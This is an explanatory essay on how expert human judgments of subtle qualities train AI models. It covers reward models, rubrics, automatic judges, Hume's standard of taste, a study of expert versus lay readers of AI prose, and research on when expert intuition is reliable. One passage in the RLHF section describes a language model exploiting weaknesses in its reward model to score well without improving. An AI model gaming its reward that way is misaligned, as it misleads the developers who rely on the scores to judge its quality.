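# Expert judgments of subtle qualities as a training signal for AI

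## How human judgments are used to train AI models

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. It picks up grammar, facts and many styles, but it can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, in which people judge which of the model's outputs are better and developers adjust the model towards those outputs. This method is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

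A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs for training, and an item is one thing the rater judges, such as an answer, a story or an image. Many judgments need no special skill. For example, almost anyone can tell that an answer is in the wrong language. A subtle quality is one that practised judges can detect but most untrained people cannot. A screenwriter may notice that a story loses its structure halfway through, and a doctor may notice that accurate advice will needlessly frighten a parent. Developers now pay experts to judge such qualities and train models on their judgments.

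### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, divides the standard process into three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, they ask raters to compare pairs of the model's answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they use those scores to train the language model further.

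The survey takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example consists only of the question, the two answers and a label showing which one the rater preferred.

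Developers ask people to compare answers because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because tone or creativity has no single correct version to imitate. Comparisons are also often easier and more reliable than numerical scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory.

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

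P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B and e ≈ 2.718

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then the difference d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so raters should prefer A about 73 times in 100. Other differences give the following rates.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
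| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Adding 10 to both scores changes none of this, because the difference between them stays the same. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy that developers must test on comparisons they didn't use to train it.

Developers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Early in training, these numbers are poor guesses. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to the answer the rater preferred and 0.7 to the one the rater rejected. By the formula, the rater's actual choice had a probability of only 38%. The training algorithm then slightly changes the reward model's internal settings to raise this probability, and does the same for all the other comparisons. After training,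 the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If nothing restrains this process, the language model can drift into exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, producing answers that score well without being better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity they try to maximise is

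average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. With τ at 0.5, a change that raises the average score by 1 but adds 3 to the distance has a net effect of 1 − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5, so training will avoid it. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the raters' choices between answers.

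Using the Bradley–Terry formula to infer scores from preferences illustrates why it matters who the raters are. If two answers are equal except that A has a subtle merit B lacks, and experts prefer A 95 times in 100, the fitted score difference is about 2.9. If the raters are all novices who cannot perceive the merit, they split evenly, the fitted difference is zero, and the reward model learns nothing about the merit. In a panel of one expert to every four novices, A wins 59 times in 100 and the difference shrinks to about 0.36. If B also sounds more confident and the novices like confidence, the difference can turn negative, and training then pushes the language model away from the merit.

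### Rubric scores and automatic judges

Raters can also score one item at a time against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with descriptions of what earns each score. For example, if a parent asks a chatbot whether a child with a fever should see a doctor, a paediatrician's rubric might give three points for asking the child's age, four for naming the signs that call for urgent care, and three for a tone that does not alarm. An answer that does everything except ask the age earns seven out of ten. That score can be used directly as the reward in training, or to train a reward model. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, points out that reward models can learn from ratings as well as from pairs.

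Mercor recruits experts for AI developers. According to the CNN reporter Hadas Gold, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, the experts draft a rubric after consulting others in their field and use it to grade a model's responses, and the model is then trained to get good grades. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, watches for responses that are misleading or alarmist. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. One such task took hours, and reviewers later checked the result.

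A rubric records the reasons for a judgment, which a bare comparison leaves out. But it can include only what someone can put into words, and Chiao told Gold that a doctor's experience includes a "gut feeling" that goes beyond the patient's history and lab values. Mercor met a different problem when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that people differ about what is funny, and that the job needed experts who knew how humour varies from place to place.

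Comparisons and rubric scores are both expensive when experts supply them. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's average rate as $105 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 judgments that take ten minutes each would cost $1.75 million. Developers therefore often do most of the grading with an automatic judge, a language model instructed or trained to grade outputs in place of a human rater. The judge may choose between two answers or apply a rubric that experts wrote.

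The developers then have to check the automatic judge against human labels. Experts judge a few hundred items that weren't used to build it, the automatic judge grades the same items, and the developers count how often the two agree. Suppose the items are 200 pairs, and the two agree on 170 of them, or 85%. Choosing at random would have produced agreement on about 100, so researchers use coefficients that correct for chance. Two experts might also agree with each other on only 160, in which case 170 is about as high as the developers could expect. Even after correcting for chance, the check doesn't show whether the experts are right, so an automatic judge could match them perfectly and repeat their mistakes.

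### Why developers pay specialists

For years, much of the human work behind AI was simple, low-paid labelling, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. According to Rutgers University's account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, that era is largely over at the leading AI companies, which now buy complex examples of professional work in science, law and medicine.

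AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work consists of, partly because ordinary ratings were no longer enough. According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on those ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, and a model can learn from millions of such checks. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

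In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models become more capable. He sells access to specialists, so he has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. Once a model stops making mistakes that laypeople would catch, their choices between two of its answers are close to random. Specialists can also struggle to stay ahead of the models. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the trade, mentions the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

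In February 2026 Gold cited an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that the business of having experts grade and correct models amounts to at least $17 billion. The specialists most in demand at Mercor, an AI training startup, were software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

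Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that poets could earn up to $150 an hour for work on poetic structure, literary nuance and emotional expression. Dagens PS puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31. Pay also depends heavily on location. The Yale researcher Julián Posada found that the platform Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) also reports his observation that a higher credential raises the advertised rate. A credential is some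 evidence of knowledge, but a developer still has to find out whether its holder can perceive a particular subtle quality in an item and judge it consistently.

### Reliability, validity and stability

People easily confuse reliability, validity and stability. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgments of the same items agree. Validity is the degree to which a judgment tracks the quality the developer wants to measure. Stability is whether a judgment stays the same over time, with another panel of raters and on new kinds of items.

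Suppose a scale reads five kilos too high. A woman who weighs 70 kilos steps on it three times and reads 75 each time. The scale is reliable because its readings agree, but it is not a valid measure of her weight. Six months later its spring has worn, and it reads 78 three times in a row, although she still weighs 70. The scale looks reliable on both days, so only someone who kept the old readings would discover that it is not stable. If the three readings had instead been 64, 76 and 70, they would be unreliable, although their average would be correct. Averaging more readings reduces this random scatter but does not remove a constant error of five kilos.

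A scale with a constant error can still show which of two people is heavier. Similarly, some raters are harsher than others across the board, a tendency known as severity, but this cancels out when a rater compares two answers because it lowers both equally. Severity does not cancel out in rubric scores, where a harsh rater's six may be a lenient rater's eight.

An error that changes from item to item is more dangerous. A scale that responded partly to height, for example, would rank a tall, thin man above a short, heavy one every time. Raters make this kind of error when they mistake length for depth, or ornate prose for good writing. They may agree with one another almost perfectly, and a reward model will learn their mistake as readily as it would have learned the quality itself.

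When only a few people can perceive a quality, it is hard to know whether their judgments are good enough to train on. Anyone can test a bathroom scale with a ten-kilo weight, but there is no comparable standard for tact or the rhythm of a line of verse. A public vote would not help, since most people cannot perceive the quality, and a second group of experts may agree with the first only because they had the same teachers.

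## Qualities that experts perceive and novices miss

A quality counts as subtle only if experienced judges can detect it better than chance in items they have never seen, using the item alone, and most untrained people can't, even with the same time and instructions.

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair are alike, except that in one the narrator explains feelings the scene has already shown. Someone who guesses will pick out the over-explained story in about 50 pairs. If practised editors find it in 85 and untrained readers in 53, the quality is subtle. If the untrained readers also find it in 85, the quality is real but not subtle. If the editors find it in only 52, there is no reason to think they perceive it, even if they can describe it well. Subtlety is a matter of degree, and a quality that beginners miss may be plain to them after a month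 of practice.

### Facts, preferences and conventions

Experts also differ from novices in ways that are easy to mistake for perception, such as knowing more facts. A pharmacist may reject a chatbot's answer because it recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, but a layperson who has been told that the drugs clash can reject it just as reliably. One sentence of explanation can't teach a reader to recognize over-explained feelings in the same way, because a reader can learn the definition in a moment and still miss the next example.

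Experts may also have preferences that novices lack. Two readers can both see that one story has long, winding sentences and another has short ones, and still disagree about which is better. A researcher can test whether experts perceive more or just like different things by asking both groups to sort the stories by a feature, such as sentence length, instead of choosing a favourite. If novices sort them as well as experts do, the groups differ only in taste on that feature.

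A convention is a feature that counts as a merit only because a group of experts has agreed that it does. For example, the editors of a magazine may insist that characters always "say" things and never "remark" them, and teach this to each new colleague until they all agree. Editors elsewhere could have chosen the opposite rule without harming readers. Experts find it hard to recognise their own conventions, because after enough practice a breach sounds wrong to them.

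These cases call for different remedies. A developer can put a fact into a reference document and a convention into a style guide. A preference raises the question of whose preferences the model should serve. For a subtle quality, the developer needs people who can recognize it in each individual item.

### Hume's argument

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how some people can judge beauty better than others if beauty is only a feeling.

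1. A feeling of pleasure does not describe anything outside the person who has it, so it cannot be false. Beauty exists in the mind and not in the object.
2. Nobody, however, treats all tastes as equal. Hume thinks that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as absurd as someone who says a molehill is as high as Tenerife.
3. Human nature is similar enough that certain qualities in objects generally please people and others displease them. The rules of art are generalisations from experience about which qualities do so.
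4. When such a quality fails to have its usual effect, the cause is often a defect in the person or the circumstances. A man with a fever is no judge of flavours.
5. The qualities may occur in small amounts or in a confusing mixture, and then only a person with fine perception will notice them. Hume calls this delicacy of taste.
6. Delicacy is not enough without practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all of these, and the joint verdict of those who do is the standard of taste.

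Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that two of his kinsmen were once asked to judge a large cask of wine. Both said it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was emptied, there was an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The two kinsmen named different faults. Anyone who recorded only their answers would have concluded that they disagreed, although each had correctly detected part of the same object. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but that it would have been harder to convince the people who laughed.

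The key proves that there was iron and leather in the wine, but not that they made it worse, since a drinker might enjoy a trace of iron. To show that they did, Hume needs his third premise, a claim about what pleases people in general. He thinks established principles serve the same purpose in criticism as the key does in the story. One shows a bad critic a principle, illustrates it with examples whose effect that critic does feel, and then shows that it applies to the case in dispute. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* points out, Hume never gives a clear example of such a principle. The philosopher Timothy Costelloe has extracted three from Hume's remarks on poetry: a poem should be plausible, it should be coherent, and simplicity is better than excessive ornament. These are too general to settle many arguments about a particular line.

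Hume describes what goes wrong when a critic lacks any of the five marks of a true judge. A critic without delicacy notices only the obvious features of a work. One without practice is confused and hesitant, and one who has compared few works admires trivial beauties. Prejudice distorts a critic's natural feelings, and a critic without good sense misses the design and reasoning of a work. Hume also advises reading anything important more than once, because the first reading is hurried and because florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A rater who reads each chatbot answer once, under time pressure, would have difficulty telling this superficial beauty from the lasting kind.

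### The circularity objection

Hume asked how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders. Later commentators objected that his account is circular, because it defines good works as those that good judges approve, and good judges as those who approve good works. If that is the only test, the members of any clique can call a poet good because they admire the poet, and call themselves good judges because they admire a good poet.

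Hume replies that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact. Several of them can be checked without first deciding which works are good. A critic's record shows how much practice they have had, and hiding the author's name removes one source of prejudice. Hume recommends testing a palate with a mixture of small ingredients, each of which the taster must pick out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Kivy thought that using the marks avoids the circle but may start a regress. Someone must decide whether a critic has compared the right works or has enough good sense, and then someone must decide whether that person is fit to judge. The regress seems to me a bigger problem for judging good sense than for judging delicacy, which we can test with a mixture of known ingredients.

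Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that Hume escapes the circle because he can identify good art without relying on the verdict of true judges. One candidate method in Hume's essay is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still did in Paris and London two thousand years later, after fashions, governments and religions had changed. The test is not perfectly independent, since teachers and scholars helped to keep Homer in front of readers, and it is far too slow for judging a chatbot's answer. But it suggests that we can escape the circle in practice by choosing judges for their success on items whose quality is already settled, then relying on them for new ones.

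Even well-qualified judges may not feel the same way about a work. *Hume's Standard of Taste*, a 2016 blog post, quotes the philosopher Malcolm Budd's complaint about Hume's "blithe optimism" on this point. The post largely agrees with James Shelley's reply to Budd, but describes as extreme Shelley's view that true judges never disagree. Hume himself allowed for some blameless differences, such as a reader liking Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Two good judges might therefore both notice that a passage is sentimental but differ over how much that matters.

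### Three tests of whether there is something to perceive

Hume's argument and the objections to it suggest three tests. The first is whether there is an independent criterion, meaning evidence about the quality that does not come from the judges, such as the key in Hume's cask. For people who sort day-old chicks by sex, the criterion is the sex of the grown bird. A developer can sometimes create such evidence by having a skilled writer add one intended flaw to a good answer and record where it is. The developer then checks whether raters find it. Like the key, this can show that raters detect the change, but not whether the change makes the answer worse.

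Blind discrimination means telling items with the quality from items without it when nothing else gives the answer away. The researcher hides the authors' names, shuffles the order and uses new items. If a judge picks correctly in 15 of 20 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a guesser would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Novices have to take the same test to establish whether the quality is subtle.

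The remaining test is whether judges who learned from different teachers and different examples agree. If they do, shared training is unlikely to be the reason, but they may still share a bias that most people have, such as a preference for longer answers.

A thought experiment shows why one test is not enough. A writing teacher calls a paragraph "grounded" if its last stressed vowel is long, as in "stone", but not if it is short, as in "brick". The teacher never explains the rule and only corrects the students' attempts on thousands of paragraphs. After a year, the students agree on 95 of 100 new paragraphs and sincerely hear a groundedness that outsiders do not.

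The students can identify grounded paragraphs in a blind test, and a phonetician's record of the vowels confirms their verdicts. The school has therefore learned to perceive a real and subtle feature. But the students' belief that grounded paragraphs are better is only a convention. Ordinary readers neither enjoy these paragraphs more nor remember them longer, and editors from another school, asked which paragraphs are better written, choose grounded ones half the time.

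If the other school's founder had studied under the same teacher, its editors would have agreed, and researchers would have mistaken the convention for a real quality. A researcher therefore has to trace who taught whom. Disagreement is not conclusive either, because the second school's editors may never have learned to listen for something that matters.

Now suppose the teacher had labelled the paragraphs by tossing a coin. The students could memorise the labels and agree about every paragraph from class. Only a test on new paragraphs, where they would agree no more often than chance, would show that they had just memorised the labels.

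### Expert and general readers of AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025; revised March 2026) compared expert and general readers. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated native English speakers from the United States and Britain, recruited online.

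The MFA writers first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task with the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which produced another 90 pairs.

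Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They saw the pairs in random order, without knowing who or what had written the passages. For writing quality, they chose the better-written passage. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. They had to give reasons, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write them. The experts judged one another's work but never their own.

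The main results are odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one, so 1 means no preference and a figure below 1 means a preference for the human passage. When readers choose between two passages, this ratio makes preferences look larger than they are, because it squares the odds. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))². The experts' ratio of 0.13 for prompted AI therefore means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, whereas reading 0.13 as ordinary odds would give 12%. The table also gives kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

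| AI and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: chose AI | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

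The averages for prompted AI combine models that experts rated differently. When judging quality, experts chose GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time and Claude 43% of the time. Experts and general readers differed most on GPT-4o, which general readers chose 62% of the time.

After fine-tuning, the experts' preference reversed, and they chose the AI passage more often than the human one on both questions. Their preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02. The comparison somewhat favored the AI passages, because the researchers had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned output, while at least some of the human passages kept their spelling mistakes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal in a companion study with the same number of experts and 131 lay judges. Experts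 in that study preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards.

### Perception or taste?

Several findings suggest the experts perceived something the general readers missed. In one pair of passages, a human writer and GPT-4o each imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte in a scene about a man who comes out by email. All three experts preferred the human version. Two objected to GPT-4o's comparison with spaghetti, two to its comparison with tarot cards, and two to its last line, which spelled out what the passage had already made clear. Judges expressing only private tastes would be unlikely to pick out the same phrases.

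The experts' choices also correlated with scores from Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' statistical model of the prompted condition, an expert had a 69% chance of choosing a passage with a low score of 0.1 and a 31% chance of choosing one with a high score of 0.9. General readers slightly favored high-scoring passages, with a 44% chance of choosing one at 0.1 and a 56% chance at 0.9. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the Pangram score and the experts' choices, leaving most of it unexplained. To measure that density, the team had a language model list possible clichés and counted only those that two of the researchers independently accepted.

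Fine-tuning removed most of these signs. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés no longer significantly explained the experts' choices. The experts now chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and this reversal makes it unlikely that they had simply been loyal to human writers. Although 58% is close to an even split, their kappa rose to 0.67, so they largely agreed about which pairs had the better AI passage and were not choosing indifferently.

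But the general readers chose prompted AI on quality 57% of the time, and they would have chosen it about half the time if they had seen no difference. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges tended to praise flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular literary devices. Dhillon similarly said in UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness put the experts off. The same smoothness may have pleased the general readers. Some of them may also have noticed the clichés and not minded, which would be a difference in taste.

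The experts' agreement could also partly reflect convention. They came from a small number of American writing programmes, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon note that such programmes have long taught slogans like "Show, don't tell". One expert defended a choice by writing that the better passage showed and the worse one told. The rule may well identify a real merit, but agreement among people who learned it in similar classrooms cannot establish that. Editors and novelists with no connection to these programmes would better test whether experts converge.

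The experts probably perceived faults that many general readers overlooked. Their belief that those faults made the prose worse is a shared judgment of taste, and the study has no independent standard of good writing to check it against. The experts were detecting faults common in prompted AI prose rather than recognising AI itself, and fine-tuning removed many of those faults. In interviews after the experiment, many writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing.

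A further experiment could separate perception from taste more clearly. Researchers would ask both groups to underline every cliché and every over-explained feeling, without saying which passage they preferred. The general readers would then see the experts' underlining and choose again. Hume expected many people to enjoy a fine stroke once someone had pointed it out, and the same may be true of noticing a fault. General readers who changed their minds had probably missed something, while those who saw the faults and still preferred the passage had different tastes.

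## When practice makes judgment reliable

Long practice makes some professionals far better judges than beginners. Others, such as long-range political forecasters, do no better than people who read the newspapers. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who had approached expert judgment from opposite sides, worked together to explain the difference. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, including his own. In the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

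### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a newborn is becoming seriously ill does much the same thing as someone who can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired, and both may be unable to name the cue.

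Such recognition can be skilled only under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, where the cues have a stable relationship to whatever the judge wants to know. Infected babies and burning buildings both show early signs of trouble. Share prices don't give such signs, because a price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players get better at recognising favourable bets even though they lose many hands.

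The judge must also have had the chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. People learning to sort chicks by sex, for example, can have each mistake corrected immediately.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In the early twentieth century, one physician often had a hunch about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach wrong intuitions "wicked".

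The physician presumably felt as sure as the nurse. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that it is safer to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the judge has had to learn its regularities. A reputation among colleagues is also weak evidence. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against identifying experts by how they reason. They require that an expert perform better than other people and be able to repeat that performance.

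### Tasks that favour experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers who were critical of experts had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics. He found expertise in livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and chess masters, among others. Psychiatrists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts were among those who did poorly.

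Shanteau then listed the task features that go with good and poor performance. The last column below applies his list to rating a chatbot's answers.

| Feature of the task | Good performance | Poor performance | Rating a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Subject | Things | Human behaviour | Often a reader's reaction |
| Experts' view of the material | They agree | They disagree | Varies with the quality |
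| Problems | More predictable | Less predictable | Varies with the quality |
| Attitude to errors | Some expected | Few expected | Some expected |
| Repetition | Repetitive | Unique | Repetitive |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Rare |
| Analysis | Objective | Subjective only | Mostly subjective |
| Splitting the problem into parts | Possible | Not possible | Partly possible, with a rubric |
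| Decision aids | Common | Rare | Depends on the developer |

Rating text meets only some of the conditions that make judgment reliable. The text doesn't change while the rater judges it, and the rater sees hundreds of similar items, but raters rarely learn whether their judgments were right. A developer can improve some of these conditions by writing a rubric or by giving raters practice items with known answers.

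Reliability also varies within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that important tasks in some fields, including intelligence analysis and legal reasoning, may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They work at Forum AI, which builds automatic judges from expert opinion. Shanteau, however, lists both intelligence analysts and court judges as poor performers. Both claims can be true if analysts are good at some tasks, such as weighing a source, and bad at others, such as predicting a war. In that case, a developer has to show that the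 conditions hold for the particular judgment it is buying.

### Simple rules against expert judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at college and relapse among patients. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

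Later reviews found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas were more accurate in 63 of the studies and clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The gap can be much larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that combining information about applicants by formula instead of by judgment improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

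People are good at gathering information, according to Kuncel and colleagues, but less good at combining it. They analyse the problem with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. If a judge has no insight beyond a weighted sum of the cues, the model gives

accuracy = regularity × knowledge × consistency

Accuracy, regularity, knowledge and consistency are all correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Regularity is how well the best possible weighting of the cues predicts the outcome, and if it is zero, accuracy is zero too. Knowledge is how closely the judge's usual weighting matches the best one, and consistency is how closely the judge sticks to that usual weighting from case to case. If regularity is 0.6, knowledge is 0.8 and consistency is 0.7, the judge's accuracy is their product, about 0.34. A formula that applied the judge's own weighting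 every time would have a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.48.

Lewis Goldberg tested such formulas in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The patients had been diagnosed independently. From each clinician's decisions he worked out how much weight that clinician gave to each of 11 scores, then used the weights to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Clinicians sometimes departed from their usual weighting because they thought a case was special, and on balance these departures made their judgments less accurate.

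Goldberg needed the true diagnoses only to check his formulas, not to build them, so the method can be used even for a quality like tact, which has no outcome to predict. A reward model similarly learns the general pattern in its raters' choices, and it can be more consistent than any one of them. But a formula reproduces a judge's mistaken weights along with the good ones, and a formula based on a judge who knows nothing is useless, however consistent it is.

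This suggests that experts rating work should score each criterion separately, and that a fixed rule should combine the scores. An editor who gives one overall mark may, without noticing, weight voice heavily in one story and pace in the next. If a rule always gives voice 40% of the marks, the editor still has to judge how good the voice is, but no longer decides how much it matters.

Research on predicting reoffending supports adding structure to expert judgment, but it is less clear how much of the final decision to leave to the expert. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgments and found that structured tools predicted offending better than unaided judgment. With one kind of tool, the expert considers a set list of factors and then makes the final decision. A 2007 Canadian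 government review, *The accuracy of recidivism risk assessments for sexual offenders*, found that the accuracy of this approach fell, on average, between that of formulas and that of unaided judgment. But a more recent analysis, summarised by Palo Alto University, found no significant difference in accuracy whether an expert or a formula made the final decision. Even with structure, the predictions were not very accurate, and only 41% of people classed as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to commit a violent offence.

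Goldfarb and colleagues read Meehl's finding as a reason to turn expert judgment into explicit procedures. The evidence supports their view more strongly for combining criteria than for choosing them. In Meehl's studies, the choice of factors could be checked against a later outcome, but a rubric for tactful replies usually has no such outcome to check against. A fixed rule may also miss merits that depend on how the parts of a text work together.

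### The same wine three times

Goldberg inferred that his clinicians were inconsistent, but Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery in California, measured the inconsistency of wine judges directly. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted a flight of 30 wines without being told that three of the glasses were poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

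Only about 10% of the judges consistently scored glasses of the same wine within a single medal class. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. People who rate text may also be more consistent at spotting faults than at ranking merits, but this would have to be tested separately.

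The three glasses held the same wine, so the differences came from the judges and the conditions of tasting, such as tiredness or the taste of the previous wine. The design tests the reliability of the scores, not their validity. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why the judges did so badly. Wine has stable chemical properties that a taster can learn to detect, but nobody tells competition judges afterwards which medal a wine deserved, whereas Hume's two tasters could check their judgments against what was at the bottom of the cask.

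Hodgson also compared results across competitions. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, that among wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% won nothing in at least one of the others. This is weaker evidence of unreliable judging than the repeated glasses, because even if a good wine had only a 30% chance of winning nothing each time, 76% of such wines would win nothing at least once in four further competitions.

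### What feedback raters get

Therapists see how a client reacts, so they quickly learn whether a remark caused offence or made the client talk. They learn much less about whether it helped in the long run, partly because a client who stops coming may have recovered or given up. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on psychotherapists' long-term judgments as delayed, sparse and ambiguous.

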